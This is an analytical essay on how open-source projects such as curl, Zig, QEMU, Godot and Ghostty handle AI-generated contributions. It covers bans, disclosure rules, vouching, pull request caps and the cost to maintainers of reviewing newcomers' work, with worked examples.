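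curl considered dismissing minor vulnerabilities altogether. But a reporter can appeal to the organisation behind the CVE catalogue, and if curl refuses to list a real vulnerability, someone else can do so. The team can still decide that a problem is not a vulnerability. Stenberg wants to do this more often when an AI has combined options that nobody would use together, because publishing such a flaw makes work for everyone who has to respond to it and protects no one. curl's disclosure policy lists many kinds of problem that do not count, and asks people to explain their findings briefly in their own words instead of pasting in long AI-generated text.

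Pull requests made with AI also increased steeply that autumn. Stenberg did not object to them in general, but the quality varied, and he suspected that some contributors did not understand the changes their agents had made. In October curl lowered the limit on open pull requests to two per contributor. The limit applies whether or not the contributor uses AI, so the maintainers don't have to work out who wrote the code.

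Unlike arXiv's monthly limit, this cap adjusts to the reviewers' pace. If maintainers merge or close each pull request within a week, a contributor can send two a week, but if they take a month, only two a month. Contributors also have a reason to finish the first two properly, since each takes up one of their two slots until maintainers merge or close it. A second account would get around this cap too.

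The cap does not apply to vulnerability reports, so someone who already has two pull requests open can still report a serious flaw the same day. Holding back a patch usually leaves curl no worse than before, while an unreported flaw stays open to attackers.

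## Zig: a ban meant to protect investment in contributors

Zig is a programming language for software that needs close control over the computer, such as databases and compilers. A nonprofit, the Zig Software Foundation, employs its creator, Andrew Kelley, and pays about five contractors. While curl judges AI-assisted work on its merits, Zig refuses all of it. The foundation says most of the AI patches it received were bad, but its main argument would also apply to good ones. It wants to spend reviewing time on newcomers who may contribute for years.

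The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Zig's April 2026 rule, which barred large language models (LLMs, the systems behind AI chatbots) from issues, pull requests and bug tracker comments, including for translation. By July, Zig's *Code of Conduct* also forbade people to paraphrase AI text, correct their spelling with an LLM, share ideas that came from brainstorming with one, or use one to find bugs.

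### Cro's argument

Loris Cro, the foundation's vice-president of community, explains the policy in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026). Free contributions create work for maintainers, who could often make a change themselves with less effort than it takes to help a stranger get a patch into shape. Zig still tries to help newcomers finish imperfect pull requests rather than rejecting them, even though it receives more than it can handle.

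It does so because most of a contributor's value comes after the first patch. Helping with that patch is a bet that its author will become skilled and trusted, so Cro borrows the poker saying "you play the person, not the cards". Some of these newcomers have become valuable contributors, including Frank Denis, who went on to do much of the work on Zig's cryptography library.

Zig can no longer invest in every contributor. Some good pull requests have waited so long for review that their authors may have lost interest, and in *Zig 2026* (2026), a JetBrains interview, Kelley said that more than 200 pull requests were open. Reviewers must choose whom to help, and Cro thinks AI use makes a first patch a poor guide to its author. A trusted contributor has to know the code, think through each change and deal with problems that appear after the merge. Some of the AI patches Zig received did not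 compile, and some first submissions ran to 10,000 lines. Others looked fine, but when reviewers asked questions, the contributors passed on an LLM's mistaken answers.

Cro accepts that an LLM user could still be a valuable contributor. But many other newcomers who don't carry this risk are waiting, so he considers it irrational to bet on the LLM users.

### The value of a first patch

An invented example shows how the argument works. Suppose it takes six hours to review a newcomer's first patch and coach its author, and the patch saves the team one hour of its own work. The team loses five hours. If one newcomer in ten later saves the team 100 hours, the average newcomer is worth

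0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5 hours.

If only one AI user in 50 returns, the project loses an average of 3 hours per AI user (0.02 × 100 − 5). It breaks even if one in 20 returns.

Suppose an AI user sends a perfect patch. Reviewers don't need to coach the author, but they don't know the patch is perfect and take four hours to check it. If the team could have made the change in one hour, it loses three hours. The author's later work is worth two hours on average, so the team still loses one hour overall. Willison raises a similar point when he asks why a maintainer would review a patch that an LLM mostly wrote instead of giving the problem to their own LLM.

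The result is very different if the patch solves a hard problem. The table gives the average gain or loss in hours, including later contributions.

| AI users who return | Ordinary first patch | Perfect patch that saves 1 hour | Perfect patch that saves 20 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 50 | −3 | −1 | +18 |
| 1 in 20 | 0 | +2 | +21 |
| 1 in 10 | +5 | +7 | +26 |

Cro's argument is therefore strong for small fixes the team could easily make itself, but weak for difficult work it would otherwise go without.

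A backlog strengthens the case for the ban. If reviewers have 600 hours a year for newcomers, they can help 100 of them. With no AI users among the 100, ten become regular contributors and the team gains 500 hours. If half are AI users, of whom only one in 50 returns, six become regulars and the team gains 100 hours. Even a perfect small patch from an AI user with a one in 20 chance of returning is then a poor choice. Reviewing it takes four hours and gains two, while spending those four hours on newcomers who don't use AI would gain about 3.3.

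This depends on having other newcomers to help. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) cites a survey in which 81.7% of public quantum-computing projects relied on a single contributor for maintenance. Such a project may have no queue to choose from. AI users could also come to make up most of Zig's own queue, as happened with curl's security reports, and Zig would then have to invest in some of them or in almost nobody.

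### Whether AI users leave sooner

There seems to be no published comparison of how often newcomers who use AI return and how often those who don't use it do. In a discussion on the forum Ziggit, also titled *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, someone who speaks for the Zig team says that LLM use at the very least "correlates" with a lower chance of becoming trusted, and that it tends to weaken people's grasp of a problem, which makes trust harder to build. Even if AI use doesn't lower that chance, the correlation would be enough to guide the choice of whom to help, but nobody knows how strong the correlation is.

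Zig cannot answer this from its own experience, because it bans people it catches using LLMs and gives them no chance to return. Reviewers are also more likely to notice careless users. Suppose that of 100 AI users, 80 are careless and never become regulars, while 20 are careful and four of them do. If reviewers recognise only the careless ones, they will conclude that AI users never become regulars. The true rate is 4%, which is still just below break-even in the example.

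*Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. The researchers studied Google Summer of Code, a programme that pays newcomers to work on open-source projects with a mentor. They read the mentors' private mailing list and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators. Many said that applications and first patches now revealed less about the applicant. One mentor chose an applicant with a convincing proposal, then found that the applicant did not know how to use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another mentor's student could not submit more work until the student's AI allowance renewed.

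These accounts support Cro's claim that AI makes first patches less informative. They are weaker evidence about retention, because the researchers did not interview any students or count how many stayed. Some mentors also thought AI helped students ask better questions.

Return rates vary widely even between similar projects. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026) followed early contributors to frameworks for building AI agents and found that the steepest drop-off came within 30 days of the first contribution. In the Pydantic AI project, 63.6% of 33 early contributors came back, while AutoGPT's return rate was consistently among the lowest. The study does not separate contributors by AI use, and it counts a single further contribution as a return, which is much less than saving the team 100 hours.

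Established contributors also use AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 32.5% of AI-assisted pull requests involved authors who already owned some of the project's code, compared with 39.0% of those made without AI. The most active contributors tended to use AI more. So AI use is not a bad sign in an established contributor, even if it is in a stranger. In a survey for *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), some developers said AI had made them confident enough to contribute to projects they had hesitated to join. A ban may turn some of them away before they send anything.

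A project that allows AI with disclosure could compare how many newcomers who disclose AI use and how many who don't are still contributing a year later. It would have to account for newcomers who used AI without disclosing it.

### Cro's reply on detection

Critics of the ban said that reviewers can't know whether a patch came from an LLM. Cro answers that this misses the point, because Zig is judging the contributor and not just the patch. The example suggests how a ban could work with imperfect detection, though his essay doesn't say so explicitly. Suppose that after two hours, a reviewer is convinced that the contributor is only relaying an LLM's answers. Another four hours of review would yield code worth one hour and, on average, later contributions worth two. Stopping saves a net hour and frees the reviewer to help someone else. The ban lets reviewers stop without arguing over whether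 the patch is any good.

Kelley thinks LLM use is often easy to detect. In a comment that Willison quotes, he says that LLMs make different mistakes from people, and he compares their users to smokers, who don't notice a smell that is obvious to everyone else. He admits that Zig has not caught every case. In the JetBrains interview, he said that some people now rewrite LLM text in their own voice, and that reviewers may go through several rounds of comments before they realise, which takes up the time the ban is meant to save.

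According to the Ziggit discussion, the team closes a pull request and bans its author on suspicion alone. When the queue is long, a mistaken ban mainly harms the person banned and does the project little harm, because reviewers move on to another newcomer who is about as promising. A project with few newcomers would lose more, about five hours for each human newcomer it wrongly turned away.

### Screening for commitment directly

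If Zig wants contributors who will stay, it could look for signs of commitment instead of treating AI use as a warning sign. Xing and colleagues describe mentors who choose applicants with months of earlier contributions, or who watch them write code over a shared screen. Other mentors ask contributors to explain why they made a change and how they checked it. These questions work best in a live conversation, since one mentor who asked for reasons received an AI-generated reply. Answering them also teaches the contributor something, unlike arguing about who wrote the code.

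Suppose someone talks to each new contributor for half an hour before reviewing their first patch. If this lets through 80% of future regulars and 30% of everyone else, the break-even return rate falls from 5% to about 2.6%. AI users would then be worth the time if one in 20 returned, but still not if only one in 50 did. Whether a ban is better than interviews depends on AI users' actual return rate, which nobody has measured. Interviews also discourage shy people and are hard to arrange across time zones.

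The Zig team has considered vouching through an invitation system, and Kelley said in the interview that the project might need a stronger filter on who can contribute. A team member replied on Ziggit that invitations would reduce the number of pull requests, but probably not enough for the team to review them all, so it would still give priority to people who don't use LLMs. The same discussion includes a warning against relying only on people the project already trusts. Zig does use vouching for changes to the language itself. Anyone who wants to propose one must persuade a core team member to submit and defend it.

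Forum users suggested narrower rules. One would let trusted contributors use AI, as Ghostty does. In another thread, *Bun's Zig fork got 4x faster compilation times*, a user proposed that Zig refuse large features from untrusted people, whether or not they used AI, and accept bigger patches as trust grows. Both ideas fit Cro's argument well, because a team that already trusts someone has much less to learn from their next patch. Robles and German point out that Zig explains why AI is a particular problem with newcomers but bans it for everyone. CPython, the main implementation of Python, instead applies stricter AI rules to people in mentoring programmes.

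Kelley defends a total ban as easier to enforce. If Zig accepted only good AI patches, he would have to judge which ones were good. That is a reason not to review strangers' AI patches one by one, but it is a less convincing reason to refuse them from a short list of trusted people.

### Translation, disability and bug reports

Under the ban, contributors may still post in their own language, and readers can translate the posts with whatever tool they like. This is some extra work for readers, but they can see what the person wrote. It may also protect second-language writers from false accusations like those that detectors produced at Stack Overflow, because they don't have to submit polished English that looks machine-written. Contributors who don't want to stand out may still find this policy less welcoming than one that let them translate their comments before posting.

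The rule is harder on people who rely on LLMs because of a disability. It does not forbid ordinary spelling checkers or screen readers, but it bars someone with dyslexia from using an LLM to correct a comment, and someone who cannot type for long from describing a change aloud and having an LLM write it. The code of conduct makes no exception for them. Xing and colleagues suggest that even organisations that prohibit AI list exceptions for accessibility and translation. Such exceptions would make enforcement harder because reviewers would have to take more claims on trust.

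Cro's argument also does little to justify the ban on finding bugs with LLMs. A reviewer may hope that someone who submits a patch will keep contributing, but a report of a real bug, such as the serious flaw that Anthropic reported to curl, is valuable even if the reporter never returns. False reports waste time, as curl found in 2025, but that is a reason to ask for a test that reproduces the bug.

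### Bun's faster compiler

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, was the best-known software written in Zig. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and its developers use AI heavily. They kept a fork (their own modified copy) of Zig, and in 2026 changed it so that Bun compiled four times as fast. Willison quotes them as saying they did not plan to offer the change to Zig because of its ban on LLM-written contributions.

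A Zig core contributor wrote in *Bun's Zig fork got 4x faster compilation times* that the team would have refused Bun's patch even without the ban. Part of the patch made the compiler analyse different pieces of a program at the same time. Zig had long planned to do this, but doing it reliably requires language changes that Bun's fork lacked, so the same program might compile on one attempt and fail on the next. The rest of the patch sped up work with LLVM, which Zig was replacing with its own code generator. That generator had already cut a full build of the Zig compiler from about two minutes to 31 seconds, and rebuilding after a small edit took less than 0.4 seconds.

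The patch was therefore probably worth little to Zig, despite its impressive result for Bun. This case does not show that the ban is harmless, because nobody can count the patches that people never offered. Bun's developers had also used Zig for years, so the argument about unknown contributors gives little reason to ignore what they had learned.

Bun has since left Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May. He announced the result in July and gave memory errors as the reason for the switch. JavaScript frees memory automatically, while Zig leaves this to the programmer, and combining the two had caused repeated leaks and crashes in Bun. Rust's compiler catches many of these mistakes and can do much of the cleanup automatically. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, doesn't blame Zig for the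 bugs or mention its AI ban.

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, disputes that the choice of language was the main issue. He blames a conflict of values, particularly over how much time to spend eliminating bugs, and says the Zig team was glad to see Bun go. Attitudes to AI may have been part of that conflict, but neither account says that the ban drove Bun away. Bun had donated $60,000 a year, about 9% of the foundation's 2024 income. The donations stopped after Anthropic bought Bun and before the move to Rust. Kelley adds that the purchase brought Zig a surge of low-effort AI contributions, though not from Bun's own developers.

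### Different reasons at other projects

Most of the other well-known bans rest at least partly on copyright. Gentoo, a version of Linux, adopted its ban in April 2024 over copyright, quality and ethics. A month later NetBSD, another operating system, began to presume AI-generated code was "tainted", meaning its legal origin was doubtful. NetBSD's developers may not add such code without written approval from the core team. Servo, a browser engine, cites the burden on maintainers, incorrect or insecure code, copyright and ethics.

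Contributors to QEMU, which lets one type of computer imitate another, must certify that they have the right to submit their code under the project's licence. QEMU bans AI output because it doubts that anyone can honestly certify this for it. Unlike Zig, QEMU lets people use AI to research a problem or find a bug, provided they don't submit what the AI wrote. In September 2025 Paolo Bonzini, one of its maintainers, proposed an exception for changes with little creative content, such as the same mechanical edit repeated across many files. Copyright is less of a concern for such edits, and reviewers can check them fairly easily. The catalogue Open Source Says No still listed QEMU's policy as a ban as of its October 2026 check.

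QEMU's and Zig's reasons for their bans call for different exceptions. A trusted veteran's AI code carries much the same copyright risk as a stranger's, so QEMU has little reason to exempt veterans. Zig has more reason to, because its argument hardly applies to them. Court rulings that settled who owns AI output could remove QEMU's objection without affecting Zig's. Evidence that AI users often become regular contributors could remove Zig's objection, but QEMU's copyright concern would remain.

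The makers of the game engine Godot share Zig's concern and also consider the effect on reviewers. Godot (2026) explains that volunteers find reviewing tedious but rewarding when it helps someone learn, and that giving up free time is much harder if the feedback only goes to a machine. A discouraged reviewer may stop helping human newcomers too, a loss that the calculation above leaves out. One organisation in Xing and colleagues' study had already left Google Summer of Code because it could not keep up with the extra work AI created.

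## GitHub projects: disclosure, vouching, caps and closed pull requests

Few projects on GitHub refuse AI work as firmly as Zig does. Many more have set rules for which pull requests a maintainer reads. Some require contributors to say whether they used AI. Others accept pull requests only from people a maintainer has approved, or limit how many one person can have open. A few accept no code from outsiders.

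### How contributions changed in 2025

Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, looked for the effects of AI in 294 popular repositories, where projects store their code online. They collected more than 1.2 million pull requests and 822,000 issues (bug reports and requests) from 2023 to 2025, leaving out accounts marked as bots. They used a statistical model to estimate the usual level and weekly variation of each measure in 2023 and 2024, then projected that pattern into 2025 as the counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened if it had continued. The table shows how far 2025 departed from this projection. One-time contributors are people who sent a repository exactly one pull request or issue.

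| Contributors | Change in pull requests per week | Relative change in the share merged |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | +520 (6.8%) | −1.1% |
| Repeat | +497 (6.9%) | −3.5% |
| One-time | +25 (5.8%) | −18.2% |

For one-time contributors, the share of pull requests merged was about 9 percentage points below the projection, which implies a fall from roughly 50% to 41%. Together with the rise in volume, this means projects merged about 13% fewer pull requests from these contributors than expected and left about a quarter more unmerged. But one-time contributors sent only 25 of the 520 additional pull requests a week, so a gate that stopped only them would have left nearly all of the growth in place.

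The estimates are rough. The estimated drop in the overall merge rate is smaller than the drop in either group, even though every pull request belongs to one of the two. This is probably because the model projected each series separately.

Using 2025 as the break also limits the study's conclusions about cause. AI coding tools spread gradually and were already common in 2023 and 2024, so the baseline includes some AI use. The researchers chose 2025 partly because that was when maintainers' complaints converged. They could not see who used AI and had no comparison group of projects unaffected by AI, so the estimates include the effects of anything else that changed that year. If maintainers began closing strangers' pull requests unread, the merge rate would also have fallen, even if the work was no worse. As a check, the researchers tested a false break in January 2024. There was no false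 effect on pull requests, but there was one on issues, so the study's results for issues are much weaker.

Even a merge rate of 41% may be high enough to justify reviewing strangers' work. In the earlier reviewer-hours example, where a good submission saved 20 hours, review broke even at an acceptance rate of 18.4%. If a good submission saves only five hours, the break-even rate rises to 39%. On those assumptions, a project that refused all one-time contributors would lose a lot if they sent substantial work, but almost nothing if they sent small tidy-ups.

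### Pull requests that maintainers call slop

For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests with words such as "slop" or "AI spam" in the title or a label. After removing false matches by hand, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, and stayed above 320 in June and July. The true numbers are higher, because most projects don't label slop.

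Maintainers or bots closed nearly all of these pull requests, and only 11 were merged. Half of the rejected ones were closed within about six and a half hours. These outcomes are weak evidence of the pull requests' quality, because a maintainer who writes "slop" on one has usually already decided to reject it. The typical pull request was small, with 37 lines added or deleted, and two-thirds linked to an existing issue in the project.

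The reasons maintainers gave ranged from failed builds to a feeling that the code looked AI-generated, which they mentioned for 117 pull requests. In 76 cases the change duplicated another open pull request, and in 92 the maintainer saw no value in it. For 439, maintainers gave no reason. Transformers, a library for running AI models, and Click, a Python library for command-line programs, together account for 339 of those unexplained rejections and 42% of the whole sample. Only 4% of contributors protested, but someone wrongly accused might also leave without arguing.

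### What the written rules require

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI help, 51% required contributors to disclose it, and 74% required a person to take part, usually by checking and understanding the code. They found no policy in the other 882, so these percentages do not describe open source as a whole.

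*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) later examined 281 policies from a larger sample and found that 83% permitted or encouraged AI in code and 15% forbade it. This doesn't show that projects became more welcoming, because the sample and the categories had both changed. Twenty-eight percent of the policies, including many that accept AI in code, forbid AI-written comments or replies to reviewers.

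The rules are new and still changing. Of 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, 84 date from 2026, and maintainers had already revised about half of the 92. The most common response to slop named in policies is to close the pull request with little or no review. Hora and colleagues counted 91 mentions of this, but only three of a cap on pull requests and three of a public list of offenders. This probably undercounts caps, since a maintainer can set one on GitHub without writing it into a policy.

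### Disclosure

The terminal program Ghostty first relied on disclosure. Its policy requires contributors to name any AI tool they used, say how much of the work it did, and be able to explain the change without its help. A reviewer who knows that an agent wrote a patch can look harder for the mistakes agents make, or ask questions before reading the code.

Disclosure screens contributors by their honesty, which works only if honesty doesn't harm them. Suppose a patch has a 40% chance of acceptance if its author discloses AI use and a 60% chance if they hide it, but hiding it also carries a 10% risk of a ban. Disclosing is then the better choice only for someone who would lose more than twice as much from a ban as they would gain from an acceptance. That may be true of a regular contributor, but probably not of someone who wants one merged patch for a CV.

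Some projects try not to penalize contributors for disclosing AI use. Deno, a program for running JavaScript, says that using AI carries no penalty but that it will reject a pull request if it suspects undisclosed use. Rules also conflict between projects, so a person who follows one project's rule can break another's by accident. Several projects require a note about AI use in the commit message, the short text that accompanies each saved change, while the Python library Requests tells contributors to remove any note that names an AI tool as co-author.

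Only 14% of the contributors in Raskin and colleagues' sample disclosed AI use at the start, and another 2% did so after a maintainer asked. This is poor compliance if the rest used AI, but the sample leaves out contributors whose AI-assisted work nobody flagged, and they may disclose more often. Rahman and colleagues mention a study that found more disclosure and fuller review discussions in projects that adopted AI policies. Projects with more engaged maintainers may be more likely to write a policy, so the policy may not have caused the difference.

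### Vouching

Ghostty later moved to an invitation system. On 7 February 2026, its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, announced Vouch, a tool for running such a system (Willison, 2026). A project using Vouch keeps a text file of the people it has vouched for and those it has denounced. Maintainers can add a name by commenting on an issue, and software can close a pull request if its author has not been vouched for. Each project decides who may vouch and on what grounds, so the tool sets no standard of quality.

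A newcomer therefore has to make a good impression before anyone reads their code. This helps if maintainers can learn something useful from a short introduction. Suppose 100 strangers want to contribute, 20 of them with good patches. With the values from the reviewer-hours example, reviewing all 100 patches gains 180 hours. Now suppose each stranger first writes an introduction that takes a maintainer five minutes to read, and maintainers vouch for 80% of the good contributors and 30% of the others. They then review only 40 patches and gain about 216 hours.

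That advantage disappears if about 13% of the good contributors leave rather than ask for approval while all the others still apply. If 30% of the good ones leave, the gain falls to about 135 hours, well below the gain from reviewing everything. A project short of reviewers could still prefer vouching, because it cuts the number of reviews by more than half.

Projects can also share their lists, so a contributor trusted by one project doesn't have to start again at the next, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. In *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, a developer called rosslazer describes a website that collects the public lists and scores each person, giving more weight to approval from popular repositories. The developer plans to let projects use the scores to approve people automatically.

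Sharing approvals between projects saves honest contributors time, but it also spreads mistakes. If each of 50 projects has a 1% chance of approving a particular attacker, and the mistakes are independent, the attacker has a 39% chance of getting at least one approval. If every project accepts the others' approvals, one is enough to be approved at all 50. Ghostty also invites other projects to use its list of denounced people, so a false accusation there could get someone blocked elsewhere.

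### Caps on open pull requests

In June 2026 GitHub (2026) introduced a setting that lets any project cap the number of open pull requests from outsiders, much as curl does. Maintainers can exempt people they trust. Drafts don't count towards the cap, but pull requests that an agent submits for a person do. In August GitHub extended the setting to whole organisations (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*).

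A cap limits only the number of pull requests. Andrew Lamb helps maintain DataFusion, a program for querying data. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), he writes that the project adopted limits because some people had sent it ten or more pull requests in a day.

Raskin and colleagues' figures suggest that caps would stop only a minority of slop. The 1,786 flagged pull requests in their data came from 1,074 people, most of whom sent just one. Even a lifetime limit of one flagged pull request per person per project would have let through about 1,200, a reduction of roughly a third.

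GitHub's caps are looser than that, because contributors can open another pull request as soon as a maintainer closes one. At the typical closing time of six and a half hours, someone allowed three open pull requests could send 11 bad ones a day. A careful contributor whose three substantial changes each wait a month for review could send nothing else in that time. Exempting people with a good record solves this problem for regular contributors but not for newcomers.

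The evidence that caps work comes mainly from GitHub. *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes maintainers of AutoGPT, OpenClaw and the software installer Homebrew. The AutoGPT maintainer says the limit has made the team want to review again, which matters when reviewers are volunteers. But GitHub chose the quotations and gives no figures for reviewing time, merge rates or newcomers before and after the change. It reports that developers now merge more than 90 million pull requests a month across the site, up from 25 million in January 2023. That figure includes pull requests that teams merge from their own members, so it doesn't measure the workload from outside contributors.

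### Godot's limits on newcomers

The game engine Godot's 2026 policy requires anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests to get a maintainer's permission before adding a feature or substantially reorganising code. Newcomers can still fix bugs and improve the documentation. Godot wants them to learn the code and earn trust on small tasks, where a mistake does less damage.

The rule saves the most time on large changes that nobody requested. It does less about small AI-written fixes. An agent can produce many of these, and four are enough for a contributor to leave the restricted group. Godot therefore also requires everyone to write substantial code themselves and disclose any smaller use of AI. According to Hora and colleagues, Godot presumes that a change of fewer than 15 lines is trivial.

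### A stranger's patch or a clear bug report

Some projects no longer accept code from outsiders. GitHub announced in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (February 2026) that maintainers could limit pull requests to approved collaborators or turn them off entirely. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) names two projects that refuse outside pull requests: tldraw, which makes software for drawing on a shared canvas, and Flue, a framework for building agents. Flue automatically closes each outside pull request and turns it into a bug report or a discussion. The maintainers then decide whether to have their own agents write the change.

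This policy makes sense if writing code has become the easy part of fixing a bug. Suppose a maintainer working by hand needs four hours to fix a bug and an hour and a half to review a stranger's patch, so the patch saves two and a half hours. With an agent, the maintainer might need only one hour to read a clear bug report, instruct the agent and check its work. Checking the agent's work is quicker than reviewing a stranger's patch because the maintainer chose the approach and doesn't have to wonder whether a stranger hid something harmful in the code. Reviewing the patch would then take half an hour longer than working from the report.

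Lamb, too, would rather instruct an agent himself than through another person. The pull requests he describes contain long explanations of the code but little about the problem it solves, which is the part he cannot generate.

A patch can still be worth more than a report. The contributor may have a rare device on which the bug appears, or may have spent a week finding a fix that the maintainer's agent would miss. A good patch can also include a test that shows exactly what went wrong, which the maintainer can keep while discarding the rest. So the maintainer loses little when a patch comes with a clear report, and loses more when contributors send code without explaining the problem.

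Refusing all outside code gives nobody a reason to hide AI use, and the same was true of curl's month without reports. But maintainers then have to screen bug reports instead, which agents can also write, as curl's maintainers discovered. Newcomers also lose a common way to show that they could become maintainers.

### Maintainers' own agents

Projects that use their own agents to write fixes need those agents to be reliable. By late June 2026, the web company Vercel had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests in its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. It set up separate agents to reproduce bugs, write fixes and review them. Four weeks later, according to MacManus, Vercel said the agents wrote 25 to 35% of merged pull requests and closed 70 to 80% of issues.

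These figures show how much the agents did, but not whether users found the problems solved. An agent can close an issue by fixing the bug or by wrongly deciding that there isn't one. Astro, a web framework, has a better check, in which its agents ask the person who reported a bug to confirm that the proposed fix works before a maintainer looks at it.

Lars Grammel, an engineer at Vercel, argues that maintainers can learn to trust a particular agent with particular instructions after seeing it fix many bugs of one kind. A stranger's agent has no such record. This is an advantage for a company with a large toolkit, but a volunteer has to pay for the agents and spend time setting them up.

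Maintainers can also use agents to review what outsiders send. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, describes running review tools from Anthropic and OpenAI before he reads a patch line by line. He says they find design flaws and rare side effects that would take him hours to trace. Using models from two companies also reduces the risk that the reviewer shares the author's blind spots. He can then give the contributor specific advice, or finish an important fix himself if the contributor disappears.

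### Which remedies maintainers favour

Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers about their responses to AI contributions, then asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each of the 11 remedies that came up. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Remedy | Likely to adopt |
|---|---:|
| Stricter automated tests before review | 73% |
| Closing pull requests with obvious warning signs | 71% |
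| Checking that contributors understand their change | 67% |
| Disclosure of AI use | 63% |
| Asking for a plan or permission first | 62% |
| An AI policy that fits the project's purpose | 60% |
| Flagging risky accounts or behaviour for closer review | 58% |
| AI reviewers as a first filter | 48% |
| Judging the contributor's intent before the code | 43% |
| Verified identity or endorsement | 39% |
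| Sharing triage among more people | 34% |

The most popular remedies need little new work from maintainers. Most projects already run automated tests, and closing a 10,000-line pull request from a stranger takes seconds. Vouching ranks near the bottom, perhaps because someone has to run it. The survey measures what people expect to do, so it can't show which remedies work. Respondents also chose to take part, so people with strong views on AI may be overrepresented.

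Checking a contributor's understanding is more popular than checking their identity, even though it takes effort. Rahman and colleagues' respondents likewise judged newcomers more by how they took part in the current review than by their profiles. A newcomer without a two-year-old account can still answer a question about a patch on the first day. But a contributor can pass the question to an AI, as Zig found.

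### What gates cost newcomers

A gate that checks only account age or past merges can fail to distinguish an honest beginner from a careless person with an agent. GitHub acknowledged in February that restrictions can disproportionately affect first-time contributors acting in good faith. It is still considering automatic exemptions from a cap based on account age, organisation membership or an earlier merge, all of which a beginner is likely to lack.

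In an older study that Rahman and colleagues cite, casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote under 2% of the commits. Excluding them would therefore remove little code in the short term. Projects would lose more later if some of these contributors would otherwise have become maintainers. Zig's ban is meant to protect that source of maintainers.

In another study that Rahman and colleagues cite, about 30% of surveyed contributors whose pull requests were not accepted said the experience demotivated them or discouraged further contributions. That was before AI, and those people had usually received some explanation, or at least no accusation. A beginner whose first attempt is labeled "slop" without explanation may take it worse. Maintainers can soften the rejection with little effort by sending a standard message on what to fix and how to try again.

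### Trusted accounts

Gates that judge the sender also depend on trusted accounts staying trustworthy. Toomore Chiang objects in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (2026) that two of the best-known attacks on open source came from accounts that projects already trusted. Someone contributed to xz, a widely used compression tool, for more than two years, became a maintainer and released versions with a hidden back door in 2024. The Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their packages.

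Agents could make it easier for a patient attacker to earn a project's trust and then abuse it. If earning that trust used to take 200 hours of useful work and an agent cuts that to 20, an attacker can build trust in ten projects with the same effort. One commenter in the discussions that Afroz and colleagues studied suspected that people were already building realistic profiles for this purpose. Vouching does not help much, since the attacker's early patches are good. Chiang would put more effort into reviewing changes and managing permissions, so that one account can do less damage.

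Trusted contributors with good intentions can also send more than reviewers can handle. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) describes a 19,000-line pull request made with Claude Code by a member of the technical steering committee of Node.js, a program for running JavaScript on servers. More than 80 developers signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions. A vouching list would have let that pull request through, but a size limit that applied to everyone would have stopped it.

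### Merged patches as job credentials

Contributors can gain from a merged patch even if they have never used the software, because GitHub displays people's contributions on their profiles and employers look at them. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (2026), a maintainer called Neil describes how someone can ask an AI to list interesting projects, find problems in them and send the fixes. Neil now receives more pull requests and fewer issues, and suspects that many senders want something to show recruiters. This is one maintainer's impression, but several people in Afroz and colleagues' sources said the same.

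Job seekers still have an incentive to submit pull requests when maintainers reject most of them. If a job seeker spends ten minutes on each pull request and maintainers merge one in 20, each merged patch takes the job seeker a little over three hours. If maintainers spend half an hour reviewing each pull request, those 20 take them ten hours. A cap in each repository has no effect if the job seeker sends one pull request to each of 20 projects. GitHub acknowledges this gap and says it is exploring limits that would work across repositories.

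curl could withdraw its bounty, but an individual project can't withdraw the credit that GitHub gives. GitHub could make the credit less attractive to collect in bulk, for example by showing how many of a person's pull requests maintainers had rejected. That would give job seekers a reason to be selective, though it would also put a mark against beginners and anyone whom a maintainer wrongly accused. GitHub has instead said that it wants to give more recognition to other work, such as sorting bug reports, which would help only if agents could not do that in bulk as well.

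### AI patches that are mostly right

De Icaza's experience at SwiftTerm is much better than the flagged pull requests suggest. He estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. The early AI fixes he found in other people's copies of the code treated symptoms and were not worth merging. He says AI fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right over the past year. Many still need work, but people who used to send only a complaint now send a concrete starting point for a fix.

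He doesn't say how many he merges, and SwiftTerm may attract unusually good contributors. People who need a terminal library have usually hit a problem in their own program and want it fixed. Transformers is famous, so a merged patch there looks better on a CV, which may help explain why it had more flagged pull requests than any other project in Raskin and colleagues' sample. A small project with committed users may need only a quick AI review, while a famous one needs several checks.

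De Icaza has also had a contribution rejected under a project's AI policy. He had offered Godot a small bug fix that his team already used in its own product, and had disclosed that he worked with AI. He submitted it as a test before offering some 60 to 80 other improvements, which his team now keeps in its own copy of the engine. Agents have made that copy easy to maintain, so the team has little reason to try again.

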